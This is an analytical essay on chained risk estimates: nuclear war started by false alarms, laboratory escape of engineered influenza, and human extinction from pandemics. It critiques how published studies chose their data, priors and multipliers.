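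Every route in the tree ends with a launch decision, and the computer draws its probability independently of the other inputs, so the mean of each branch is proportional to the mean probability of a launch. With the same alarm data and tree structure, the prior of 1 event in 10 cases lowers that mean probability from 33% to 9% in calm periods and from 50% to 10% in crises, which lowers the overall mean from 2% to about 0.5% a year. A prior of 1 event in 100 cases lowers the overall mean to about 0.05% a year.

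The paper notes that its median of 0.9% is close to Hellman's later estimate of about 1% a year. This is weak support, because the paper took its crisis rate from Hellman and his estimate covers every cause of nuclear war, not only false alarms. The paper also checks that its mean isn't too high to fit with the decades that have passed without a nuclear war started by a false alarm.

### Why fewer alarms barely lower the estimate

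The alarm counts were thirty years old, so the study tested how the estimated risk would change if the true alarm rates since 1975 had been lower than NORAD's 1977–1983 figures. It multiplied those figures by a fraction that varied between 0 and 1. The estimated risk fell, but by less than the alarm rate did.

This happens because the alarm rate enters the model twice. It sets how often a false alarm has the chance to reach a leader, and it also sets n in the rule for promotion. If there were fewer alarms in the past, officers have stopped fewer of them, so there is less evidence that they reliably do. With x mid-level alarms a year for 37 years, n is 37x, and the expected number of promotions a year is

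x × 1/(37x + 2).

At two alarms a year, this is 2.63%. It falls to 2.56% at one a year and 2.44% at one every two years, so cutting the alarms by three quarters lowers expected promotions by only 7%. Once 37x is much larger than 2, the alarm rate almost cancels out and leaves 1/37. The 37 years limit how often promotions can be happening, however many alarms there were. Hellman's count of provocations canceled out of his estimate in much the same way. In the paper's results, the offset was weaker when launches were possible only in a crisis, as one would expect if fewer past alarms bear on that branch.

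The calculation assumes that no alarm has reached a leader, but the paper describes the 1995 rocket as roughly equivalent to a leader-level alarm. It counts the rocket at the launch stage, as a case in which leaders held back, but at the promotion stage it applies the rule for events that have never occurred. Counting the rocket at both stages would raise the mean chance of promotion to 2/(n + 2) and double the expected promotions in calm periods.

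Better sensors would reduce the risk more than this test implies, because the test changes the past alarm rate as well as the future one. If engineers halved the alarm rate from now on, officers would still have stopped the 74 earlier alarms, so the chance of promotion would stay at 1 in 76 and expected promotions would fall by half. The offset applies only to someone who learns that alarms were always rarer than the records suggest.

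The research group Rethink Priorities (2019), which used the 2013 result in its own review of nuclear risk, asked whether past close calls show that the world has been lucky or that the safeguards work. It observed that many of them ended when officials found no other evidence of an attack, but considered this very weak evidence for the safeguards. In the 2013 model, each alarm that officers stopped raises the estimate of how often alarms occur and lowers the estimated chance that any one alarm gets past them.

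### Rebuilding the distribution from its interval

People who want to reuse a published estimate often have only its interval. A common approach is to fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The median is then the geometric mean of the two ends. For the base case this is

√(0.0002 × 0.07) = 0.0037,

or about 0.4% a year, which is less than half the published 0.9%. The table compares both sets of results with the lognormal distributions that have the same 90% intervals.

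| | Published median | Lognormal median | Published mean | Lognormal mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch possible at any time | 0.9% | 0.4% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Launch possible only in a crisis | 0.3% | 0.07% | 1% | 2.0% |

In the base case, the fitted mean is about right, but the fitted distribution gives only a 31% chance that the risk is above the model's median of 0.9% a year, when it should give 50%. Checking only the mean would miss this error. The crisis-only fit is worse, with a median about a quarter of the published one and a mean twice the published one. The mean risk also rises slightly, from 1.8% in the base-case fit to 2.0% in the crisis-only fit, even though ruling out launches in calm periods cannot raise the risk.

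The fits fail because a lognormal distribution is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, while the simulated results are lopsided. The base-case median is 45 times the low end of the interval, but the high end is only about 8 times the median. Inputs such as the launch probability contribute to this shape. A uniform distribution from 0 to 1 has a 5th percentile of 0.05, a median of 0.5 and a 95th percentile of 0.95, so the median is ten times the low end, but the high end is less than twice the median. A run can draw a value very close to zero, which makes the product tiny, but it can't draw a probability above 1.

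An interval fixes only two points of a distribution. An analyst who also knows the median can choose a skewed distribution that fits all three points. Rethink Priorities quoted the median along with the interval, so its readers can do this.

### Old data, likely biases and the inputs that matter most

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their inputs. NORAD stopped publishing its alarm rates in the mid-1980s, so the researchers had to assume that the rates had changed little in three decades. They also assumed that the Soviet and Russian warning system works like the American one. They sampled nearly all the inputs as if these were uncorrelated, which can distort the interval.

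The authors expect several inputs to be too high. The crisis rate is based mostly on the Cold War, and crises between the United States and Russia may be less likely than those between the United States and the Soviet Union were. Uniform distributions probably overstate some of the probabilities, and the figures for nuclear terrorism come from a survey whose design probably raised the answers. But the model leaves out many ways the systems could fail, so they think the total may still be too low. They advise readers to give less weight to particular values than to ranges and overall trends.

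To find out which inputs drive the spread of the results, they ranked the 10,000 values of each input and measured how closely that ranking matched the ranking of the results. Four inputs stood out:

- the time leaders have to decide after a low-level alarm;
- the yearly number of mid-level alarms;
- the chance that an apparent attack comes from land-based missiles instead of submarines;
- the chance that leaders launch in response to a leader-level alarm.

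Their relative importance depended on whether launches were possible in calm periods.

This method measures the influence of the uncertainty that the analysts entered, and they may have entered too little. The crisis rate isn't on the list, although the risk is roughly proportional to it when launches are possible only in a crisis. The analysts had confined it to between 0 and 6% a year, with most of the weight near the middle. Hellman's one crisis is consistent with a much wider range of rates, and the crisis rate might have made the list if its distribution had covered that range. The number of mid-level alarms, by contrast, is probably on the list partly because some runs set it to zero.

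Because decision time matters, one practical proposal is for both countries to keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. If each believed that the other had done so, leaders would have longer to resolve an alarm. In the model, this lowers the median risk from 0.9% to 0.3% a year in the base case, and from 0.3% to 0.03% when launches are possible only in a crisis. The tenfold drop is more reliable than either of the two figures behind it, because both depend on the same launch probability, and an error in that probability largely cancels out of the ratio.

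## Choosing the accident data: laboratory escape of engineered influenza

Hellman had one crisis to count, and Barrett and colleagues had no mistaken launches. Analysts estimating the risk of a pandemic from a laboratory have more data, because laboratory workers sometimes catch the pathogens they handle, and American institutions report at least some of these infections. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. Two months later, Lipsitch and Inglesby used the accident reports in a two-stage chained estimate, in which a worker catches the engineered influenza virus (a laboratory-acquired infection) and the infection then spreads around the world. Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam does this kind of research, published a far lower estimate within weeks.

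### Two records of infections

The main record covers select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the United States regulates as potential bioterror weapons. From 2004 to 2010, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) received reports of 4 infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3 (BSL3), the second highest of four levels of containment. Lipsitch and Inglesby divided these by about 2,044 laboratory-years to get 0.2% a year, and multiplied by a 5% to 60% chance of global spread:

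0.2% × 5% = 0.01%

0.2% × 60% = 0.12%

They rounded the second figure to 0.1%.

The other record comes from the BSL3 laboratories of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), where workers caught 3 infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 317 years of full-time work and an infection rate of about 1% per worker-year. Multiplying this rate by the same chance of spread gives 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year.

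Per worker, the two records are much further apart than these results suggest. About 10,000 people a year had approval to work with select agents, so the CDC's 4 infections come to 4 in 70,000 worker-years, or 0.006% per worker per year. NIAID's rate is about 165 times that. NIAID counted hours actually worked, whereas some people with approval rarely enter the laboratory. But this could explain the whole gap only if the average approved person worked there for about 12 hours a year. The 70,000 worker-years also include people who worked at other biosafety levels. The NIAID record is older, and Fouchier thinks safety has improved since. Institutions may also have failed to report infections to the CDC.

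The "laboratories" in the first record are registered institutions. Lipsitch and Inglesby had no separate total for BSL3, so they included institutions working at BSL2 and BSL4 in the denominator and therefore called the rate "at least" 0.2%. However, 0.2% isn't a safe lower bound for a single laboratory. Klotz notes in *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise* that one institution may run several high-containment laboratories, which would make the rate for each laboratory lower. The average institution had 34 people with approval, more than three times the number with access to Fouchier's facility.

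### What four infections can show

This estimate uses a range only for the spread stage, although its infection rate is based on four cases. If infections occur at random at a steady rate, the 95% Poisson interval for a count of 4 is 1.1 to 10.2. Dividing by 2,044 gives 0.05% to 0.5% per laboratory-year, and multiplying the endpoints by those of the 5% to 60% range for spread gives 0.003% to 0.3%. The top of the range is now over 100 times the bottom, instead of 12 times. The same calculation for the three NIAID infections widens the other result from 0.05–0.6% to about 0.01–1.7% per worker-year.

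More accident reports would narrow the first stage but not the second. A virus can die out by chance even if each case infects more than one other person on average, because the first few cases may infect nobody. Suppose the average is 1.5. If everyone is equally infectious, the probability q that the outbreak dies out satisfies

q = exp(−1.5 × (1 − q)),

which gives q = 42% and a 58% chance of wide spread. If a few people cause most of the infections, so that the variance is ten times the average, the chance of wide spread is only about 10%. A simulation that Lipsitch and Inglesby cite put it at 10% to 20%. Nobody can measure these properties for a virus that has never infected a human being.

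### The death toll and its correction

Lipsitch and Inglesby went on to estimate how many people such a pandemic would kill. They assumed that it would infect 24% to 38% of 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. The article gave the result as 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but the inputs give

0.24 × 7 billion × 0.01 = 17 million

0.38 × 7 billion × 0.6 = 1.6 billion.

An erratum changed the two figures to 20 million and 1.6 billion. The article had put expected deaths per laboratory-year at 2,000 to 1.4 million. The low end of that range was already correct despite the tenfold error in the lower figure, because 2,000 is 0.01% of 20 million. The high end becomes 0.1% of 1.6 billion, or 1.6 million.

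The expected death toll therefore spans a factor of 800, mostly because the estimated share of infected people who die ranges from 1% to 60%. The 60% figure is the death rate among people with confirmed H5N1 bird flu. Fouchier thinks it is far too high because mild cases go unrecorded, while Lipsitch and Inglesby see little evidence that doctors have missed many such cases.

### Fouchier's calculation

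Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015), objected that historical averages ignore the safeguards in the few laboratories that do this work. He started from the same CDC record, but because none of its infections involved a virus, he put the rate below 1 per 70,000 worker-years. He then lowered the estimate at each stage in turn.

| Step | Fouchier's adjustment | Upper limit after the step |
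|---|---|---|
| **Infection, per worker-year** | | |
| No viral infections in 70,000 worker-years | – | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training, work in pairs | divide by 10 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Vaccination (65% effective) | multiply by 0.35 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure (80% effective) | multiply by 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| **Spread, given an infection** | | |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby's range | – | 5% to 60% |
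| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | divide by 100 | 0.05% to 0.6% |
| Quarantine cuts about 100 contacts to one or none | divide by 100 | 0.0005% to 0.006% |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | divide by 2 | 0.00025% to 0.003% |

Multiplying the two stages gives 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ to 3 × 10⁻¹² per worker-year. Ten people have access to the facility, so Fouchier's range for the whole facility is 2.5 × 10⁻¹² to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ a year, or once in 400 billion to once in 33 billion years.

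Both ends are about 39 million times lower than the corresponding ends of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range per laboratory-year. The choice of accident data accounts for a factor of only 14. Counting only viral infections, and entering zero as "less than one", lowers the rate by a factor of 4. Counting per worker lowers it by another factor of 3.4, because Fouchier's laboratory has 10 workers and the average institution had 34. The assumption about ferrets adds a factor of 2. The safety measures account for the remaining factor of 1.4 million, or about six of the seven and a half orders of magnitude between the two results.

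The estimates also differ in that Lipsitch and Inglesby's is for an average American institution, while Fouchier's is for one laboratory with unusual precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby had said that their figure might be too high for laboratories that exceed the BSL3 standard, or that vaccinate and treat their staff. So both sides agree that these measures help but disagree about how much.

### Safeguards that fail together

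In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that the 0.2% already reflects vaccines and prompt treatment for many of the pathogens in the record, so lowering it again for vaccines and drugs counts part of their benefit twice. They also thought that a vaccinated worker who receives antiviral drugs promptly would be about 5 to 8 times less infectious, rather than 100 times. Fouchier acknowledged that he had no data to support the factor of 10 for containment.

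The most serious problem is that several of the measures depend on somebody noticing the exposure. A worker who doesn't know about it gets no antiviral drugs and doesn't go into quarantine. This is event dependence. Fouchier's separate factors for drug treatment (5), reduced shedding (100) and quarantine (100) multiply to 50,000, but if 1 exposure in 100 goes unnoticed, most of that protection disappears. Suppose that vaccination alone still makes a worker 1.7 times less infectious, which is the best guess that Lipsitch and Inglesby quote. The combined protection is then

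1 ÷ (0.99/50,000 + 0.01/1.7) ≈ 170.

With everything else in Fouchier's calculation unchanged, the result falls from 33 billion years to about 110 million years. It falls to 11 million years if 10% of exposures go unnoticed, and to about 2 million if half do. The risk is still far below Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, largely because of the starting count and the factor of 10 for containment.

Fouchier argued that electronic monitoring and visual checks make unnoticed exposures unlikely, but such exposures do happen at other laboratories. *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Klotz, 2019) describes 11 incidents involving infections that laboratories had failed to detect or report. In 8 of them, neither the workers nor the officials knew how the infection had happened. Because Klotz selected cases that had escaped detection, they don't show what share of all exposures goes unnoticed.

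The factor of 100 for quarantine looks too large for other reasons. Fouchier scaled the risk by the number of contacts, but the one remaining contact may be the worker's partner, who is more likely to catch the virus than the average colleague or stranger. As a rough comparison, *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) simulated a virus like the original strain of the COVID-19 virus in a community of 1,000 people, starting from one infected laboratory worker. Without routine testing, the infection reached 50 or more people in 42% of runs. The best of the highlighted testing schemes, with five tests a week and isolation a day after a positive result, lowered this to 12%, a factor of 3.5. Quarantine immediately after a known exposure should work better than isolation after a positive test, but it doesn't help if nobody notices the exposure.

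Containment probably lowers the risk by a substantial factor, though nobody knows whether that factor is 10. Klotz attributes 67% of the incidents in one set of reports and 79% in another to human error, and *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (2026) cites 69% for 309 incidents from 2000 to 2021. On these figures, perfect equipment would reduce incidents by at most a third if people kept making mistakes with the same results. But sealed cabinets limit the harm from some mistakes, since a spill inside one doesn't reach the worker.

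The last factor in the table, for a virus adapted to ferrets, may be too small on Fouchier's own assumptions. He halved the probability of spread because the virus might be half as transmissible in people, but that probability doesn't fall in proportion to transmissibility. If each case would otherwise infect 1.5 people, halving this to 0.75 makes the outbreak die out, so the chance of a pandemic is practically zero. If each case would otherwise infect 3, halving this to 1.5 lowers the chance only from 94% to 58%. Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted Fouchier's assumption about transmissibility, because researchers had justified the ferret experiments as a guide to which viruses might spread among people, but they allowed that adaptation to ferrets could lower the risk modestly.

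They also raised the possibility that the whole calculation was wrong. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is, and that the true risk would then be 0.01%, the bottom of their range. That alone adds a risk of 0.001 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁷ a year, or once in 10 million years, which is about 3,300 times Fouchier's upper figure. Anyone defending a figure as low as 3 × 10⁻¹¹ needs to be almost certain of every assumption behind it.

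### What no viral infections in the record can show

According to *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013), from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, the CDC recorded 11 infections across all biosafety levels. The bacteria that cause brucellosis and tularaemia caused ten of them, and a fungus caused the other. None spread to anyone else, but these organisms rarely pass between people, so this is weak evidence that an influenza infection would not spread.

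Fouchier took the absence of viral infections to mean a rate below 1 per 2,044 laboratory-years. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the usual 95% upper limit after zero events is 3 divided by the number of years observed. The chance of no infections in N years at a rate r is exp(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. N should also include only the years in which laboratories worked on viruses at BSL3, and nobody had published that number. If it was less than about 1,530, or three quarters of the total, the upper limit exceeds the 0.2% infection rate that Lipsitch and Inglesby used for all the laboratories, so the record doesn't rule out that rate for virus laboratories.

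Laboratory workers in other countries have also caught viruses. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026) lists six SARS escapes from high-containment virus laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. In Singapore in 2003, a student caught SARS while working with West Nile virus samples that were contaminated with it. The student exposed 84 people, none of whom fell ill. Preparing staff to work with one virus may not protect them from another that they don't know is present.

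Fouchier also mentioned that a decade of transmission studies had produced no recorded infections. Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate implies only 0.12 expected infections across six laboratories in ten years, so either side would predict a decade without any.

### How many laboratories, for how long

In 2012, Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, and Edward Sylvester published an estimate that the risk of an escape was about 0.3% a year per laboratory. From this they derived a period of 12.8 years for 42 laboratories. At that rate, the chance of at least one escape reaches 80% after 12.8 years, while the average wait for an escape is about 8 years.

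Fouchier's own waiting times needed the same kind of explanation. His infection rate of 10⁻⁷ per worker-year comes to one infection in a million years for his laboratory. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, calculated a 63% chance of at least one infection within that million years. He preferred to calculate the probability of at least one infection over a fixed period, across all the laboratories that do the research.

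| Yearly probability for one laboratory | One laboratory, 10 years | 30 laboratories, 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (CDC record) | 2% | 45% |
| 0.02% (Klotz's guess for laboratories with rigorous safety) | 0.2% | 6% |
| 0.0001% (Fouchier) | 0.001% | 0.03% |

Klotz argued that even the last figure is too high a risk. He multiplied 0.03% by a 10% chance of a pandemic and by 140 million deaths, and got 4,200 expected deaths over the decade, or 14 per laboratory per year. He wrote that no ethics board would approve a study with that many expected deaths.

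Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, said that just over a handful of laboratories had done such work, all with rigorous safety measures. He also objected that Klotz had used 10% for the chance of spread without explaining why he departed from Fouchier's much lower figure. The second objection matters far more, because cutting 30 laboratories to seven lowers the result by a factor of about four, while replacing the 10% with Fouchier's upper figure of 0.003% lowers it by a factor of 3,300, from 4,200 deaths to about 1.3. Klotz had accepted Fouchier's first stage for the sake of argument but ignored his second, which contains most of the disputed reductions.

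In the same reply, Fouchier accepted three of Lipsitch and Inglesby's points: the factor of 10 was an assumption that needed further analysis, vaccines were not readily available for some bird flu viruses, and biosafety measures can't stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the laboratory. He didn't revise his estimate.

### Later counts

In his 2019 manuscript, Klotz extended the CDC record to 2003–2017 and looked for infections that laboratories had failed to detect or report, since these workers could have carried a pathogen home. He found 10 clear cases and 4 doubtful ones in 4,067 institution-years, a rate of 0.25% to 0.34%. This is not independent confirmation of the earlier 0.2%, because the two records overlap. Klotz also counted each infected person, even when several caught the same infection together. The 10 clear cases came from only 7 incidents, one of which infected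 three people in a BSL2 laboratory, so counting incidents gives a rate of 0.17%. Either count can be right, depending on the purpose, but a Poisson interval should use incidents because infections from the same accident are not independent.

Klotz also obtained incident reports that laboratories had sent to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) about work with genetically modified organisms. These showed 13 infections among 58 institutions, a rate of 1.6% to 2.8% a year, and Klotz couldn't explain why it was so much higher. The way he calculated the denominator may explain much of the difference. He counted an institution only if it had reported at least one incident, and for many the first report was the infection itself. His lower figure assumes that all 58 had been working since 2004, but it still leaves out every institution that never reported anything. Reducing that figure to 0.25%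 would require about 380 institutions. Four of the 13 infections were latent tuberculosis, which is not contagious while it remains latent.

Klotz searched papers published between 2012 and 2018 and found 14 institutions doing the research that worried him most. His definition included work on past human pandemic strains as well as modified bird flu, so it was probably broader than Fouchier's. With the CDC rate of 0.25%, the chance of at least one escape in five years is 16%. Klotz multiplied this by a 15% chance that an escape starts a pandemic and got a 2.5% chance of a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range gives about 0.7% to 8% for the same 14 institutions over five years, while the NIH rates would give 10% to 13%.

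The stage values matter just as much when the same person makes both estimates. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2017), Klotz used mostly numbers from Gryphon Scientific, which had assessed the research for the NIH, and calculated a 0.0018% chance of a pandemic from ten laboratories over ten years. In his 2019 article, he gave a 20% chance of an escape for the same laboratories and period, and a 15% chance that an escape starts a pandemic. Multiplying these gives a 3% chance of a pandemic, about 1,700 times his earlier estimate.

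Klotz justifies using records of other pathogens by arguing that people make mistakes at much the same rate whatever they are handling. A 2026 study of 1,126 laboratory incidents since 1900 offers some indirect support. CIDRAP's *Century-long analysis of biosafety incidents identifies strongest predictors of outbreaks, deaths* reports that the type of pathogen had little influence on whether an incident became an outbreak, but the cause of the incident mattered a great deal. Failure to inactivate a pathogen fully before handling it was by far the strongest predictor. The chance of spread therefore depends on how the infection happened, so an analyst shouldn't apply the same 5% to 60% range to every kind of accident. The study found 148 outbreaks, or 13% of the incidents, but this is not an estimate of the chance of spread, because people are probably more likely to record an incident that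 causes an outbreak.

Even with a complete record, an analyst would have to decide what to count. *Biosafety and biosecurity for Burkholderia pseudomallei and Burkholderia mallei* (2026) summarizes American data on 855 laboratory staff who were exposed to *B. pseudomallei*, the bacterium that causes melioidosis, between 2008 and 2024. Tests found antibodies in 12% of them and a fourfold rise in antibodies, a possible sign of infection, in five people. None became ill. In a multi-stage estimate, an analyst could enter this record as hundreds of exposures, five possible infections or no cases of disease.

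Records of illness can miss laboratory infections when people can spread a virus without symptoms, as with some strains of influenza. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* notes that nobody has firmly established the baseline rate of laboratory infections. It suggests anonymous blood tests of laboratory staff, which could reveal past infections that neither the workers nor their employers knew about.

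## Extending the chain from an outbreak to human extinction

The influenza estimates end with a pandemic, and humanity has survived every pandemic so far. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, added a stage for human extinction. They took their starting figure from the risk assessment that the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific made for the NIH.

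### How Gryphon modelled escape and spread

Gryphon Scientific's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016) covered laboratory accidents, attacks on laboratories, misuse of published findings, and the benefits of the research. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, the firm's lead investigator, Casagrande (2016), defined the accident risk as the probability of an infection outside containment, times the probability that the outbreak escapes local control, times the harm done by a global outbreak.

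Each term had its own model. Fault trees gave the probability of an infection. In one branch, an exhaust fan fails and someone mishandles the alarm that follows. A branching process, in which each infected person infects a random number of others, gave the probability that an outbreak gets out of control. A standard epidemic model then estimated how many people would fall ill and die worldwide.

The fault trees needed rates of human error, which hardly anyone had measured in biological laboratories. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, found only one source of these measurements and borrowed the other rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. These rates matter a great deal. In the fan example, the mishandled alarm was about 30 times more likely than the failed fan.

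The NIH had asked for the absolute risk, but Gryphon mostly reported ratios. It estimated that a laboratory infection with a pandemic strain of influenza at BSL3 is 0.10 times as likely as one with seasonal influenza at BSL2. In its simulations, the 5th and 95th percentiles of this ratio were 0.07 and 0.15. The range is narrow because an error in a borrowed rate affects both sides of the ratio and largely cancels out, but the range does not measure how often either infection happens.

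The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, explained that the baseline matters because a tenfold increase in a tiny risk may be unimportant, while a small increase in a large risk may matter. According to NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), nobody could estimate with any certainty the baseline risk of work with unmodified viruses.

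### Where the yearly range came from

Gryphon did estimate an absolute risk in one section of its draft report, which Klotz (2015) quotes at length in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*. The team knew of no laboratory-acquired infections over 20 years in about 100 American laboratories, most of them working on seasonal influenza at BSL2. It assumed that three had gone unrecorded, and calculated that such infections would start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. That is 0.02% to 0.13% a year for all 100 laboratories together.

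Three infections in 20 years is 0.15 a year, so the range implies that each infection has a 0.13% to 0.9% chance of starting a pandemic. The number of infections is fixed at three, so all of the range's width comes from the spread stages. Klotz mentions that Gryphon considered zero to ten infections. With the same spread values, one infection in 20 years gives a 0.007% to 0.04% chance of a pandemic each year, and ten give 0.07% to 0.4%.

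Three is also the usual 95% upper limit after a count of zero, but that limit applies only if an infection would have been noticed, and Gryphon's three infections went unnoticed. Klotz thinks there were probably more. A worker with influenza may have no symptoms, or may think they caught it from a child or a commuter.

Klotz also objected to the spread stages. Gryphon gave an infected worker a 2% chance of starting a local outbreak and a local outbreak a 20% chance of becoming a pandemic, or 0.4% overall, where Lipsitch and Inglesby had used 5% to 60%. Klotz argued that one infected researcher can start a pandemic directly, so the local outbreak is an unnecessary step, and that removing it would raise the result 50-fold. But a pandemic that begins with one worker still has to pass through a local outbreak, and splitting a stage in two doesn't lower the product if both conditional probabilities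 are right. Klotz's better evidence is an earlier model in which one case had a 10% to 30% chance of spreading widely. If that is right, the 2% is too low. Gryphon chose a low figure because laboratories monitor their workers' health and isolate them after an exposure, so the dispute is again about how well those measures work.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite the same draft for their starting range of 0.002% to 0.1% a year, and refer readers to an online supplement for the calculation. The top of their range is close to the 0.13% in Klotz's quotation, but the bottom is a tenth of the 0.02%. The bottom may be lower because containment is stricter for pandemic strains. Multiplying 0.02% by Gryphon's ratio of 0.10 gives exactly 0.002%. But the same adjustment would lower the top to 0.013%, so if this explanation is right, the two ends describe different kinds of laboratory. Either way, the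 chain to extinction begins with an absolute risk that Gryphon's staff said they lacked the data to estimate properly.

### Three multipliers without ranges

Millett and Snyder-Beattie multiply the starting range three times.

| Step | Multiplier | Low end, per year | High end, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental pandemic from US research | – | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| Add deliberate misuse | 2 | 0.004% | 0.2% |
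| Add research in other countries | 4 | 0.016% | 0.8% |
| Pandemic leads to extinction or permanent collapse | 1/10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |

The high end is 50 times the low end in every row. Each multiplier is a single number, so it scales both ends of the range equally, and the result for human extinction looks as certain as the result for a laboratory accident.

The doubling for misuse is based on Gryphon's comparison of accidents with thefts and similar acts. Casagrande calculated that if someone covertly infected a member of the public once every 50 to 200 years, the risk would match that from accidents. The multiplier therefore depends on how often such acts actually happen. At one every 50 years, misuse would add one to four times the accident risk, for a multiplier of 2 to 5. At one every 200 years, the multiplier would be 1.25 to 2. Gryphon thought past incidents were frequent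 enough to give security as much attention as safety, which is a weaker claim than saying the two risks are equal. In another article from 2017, Snyder-Beattie and two co-authors described the misuse risk as "at least as large" as the accident risk, which would make 2 a minimum.

The factor of 4 also assumes that laboratories abroad are as safe as American ones. The factor would be 2 if the American share of the research were a half instead of a quarter, and 10 if it were a tenth.

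### The extinction stage

The last multiplier matters most because it divides the result by 10,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call this figure of 1 in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary" and "excessively conservative", meaning that they deliberately chose a low number.

Counts of past pandemics cannot support an estimate of the probability that a pandemic would cause human extinction. There have been four influenza pandemics since 1918, and none came close to ending humanity. The rule for events that have never happened, which Barrett and colleagues applied to launch decisions, would give a probability of 1/6, which nobody believes. A figure in the thousandths or below has to come from arguments about biology and society.

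Some of those arguments favour a very low figure. To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach remote populations and overcome rare genetic resistance and every countermeasure, and evolution often forces a trade-off between how deadly a pathogen is and how easily it spreads. Other arguments favour a higher figure. Disease appears to have wiped out a species of rat on Christmas Island, and the Western Abenaki of North America lost 98% of their population after Europeans arrived. Untreated rabies kills nearly everyone who develops it, and chickenpox can reach more than 95% of a population. Researchers might one day combine such traits in one pathogen.

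Even this combination would not be enough by itself. A disease that infected 95% of 7 billion people and killed everyone it infected would leave 350 million survivors, so extinction would also require something else, such as a second pathogen or a collapse from which the survivors never recovered. The estimated death tolls for laboratory pandemics are much smaller. Gryphon's range for unmodified influenza was 4 million to 80 million deaths, and the highest figure that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite for a modified virus is about 1 billion. The 1 in 10,000 probability has to account for everything that would turn a pandemic of that size into extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also apply it equally to accidents and deliberate releases, although someone who wanted to kill everyone would presumably choose a pathogen more likely to do so.

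Suppose, then, that the last stage lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Endpoint multiplication gives

0.016% × 1/100,000 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁹

0.8% × 1/1,000 = 8 × 10⁻⁶.

The top of the range is now 5,000 times the bottom instead of 50 times. Drawing both numbers independently from distributions that are uniform on a logarithmic scale gives a 90% interval from about 6 × 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, a factor of about 340. Even this narrower range is nearly seven times as wide as the published one. A factor of ten in each direction is also a modest allowance for error in a number its authors call arbitrary.

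### Two other models

Millett and Snyder-Beattie didn't rely on this chain alone. One alternative extrapolates from past attacks and wars, on the assumption that deaths follow a power law, in which the probability that an event kills more than *x* people is *x* to some negative power. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons they use −0.5, so an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. The probability that an attack kills more than 5 billion is then

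(5 billion)^−0.5 = 0.000014.

They assume one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack this deadly leads to extinction, which gives an annual extinction risk of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶.

The exponent for war is −0.41, which makes the probability that a given war kills more than 5 billion people about 0.0001. Assuming one new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons cause the deaths and a 10% chance that extinction follows, the probability of extinction from biological warfare is 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

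These are also chained estimates, but they have no ranges. The result depends heavily on the exponent because the extrapolation is so long. Changing the exponent for terrorism from −0.5 to −0.4 raises the result to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and changing it to −0.6 lowers the result to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

The starting points of the curves are also a problem. The formula gives a probability of 1 for at least one death, so it should be multiplied by the rate of attacks that kill someone. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie take their rate of one attack a year from records that include hoaxes and threats. Only one of 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014 killed anyone, and 24 biocrimes from 1990 to 2015 caused one death. That is roughly one fatal attack every 16 years, which lowers the terrorism result to about 9 × 10⁻⁸. The error for war probably goes the other way. Lists of wars usually leave out those with fewer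 than 1,000 battle deaths. Starting the curve at 1,000 instead of 1 makes more than 5 billion deaths 17 times as likely, which raises the war result to about 9 × 10⁻⁶. With both corrections, the risk from war goes from about a third of the risk from terrorism to 100 times as much.

The remaining model is an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that an engineered pandemic causes extinction before 2100 was 2%. Spread evenly over 92 years, that is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that nobody had checked the respondents' calibration or corrected for who chose to answer.

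| Model | What it covers | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
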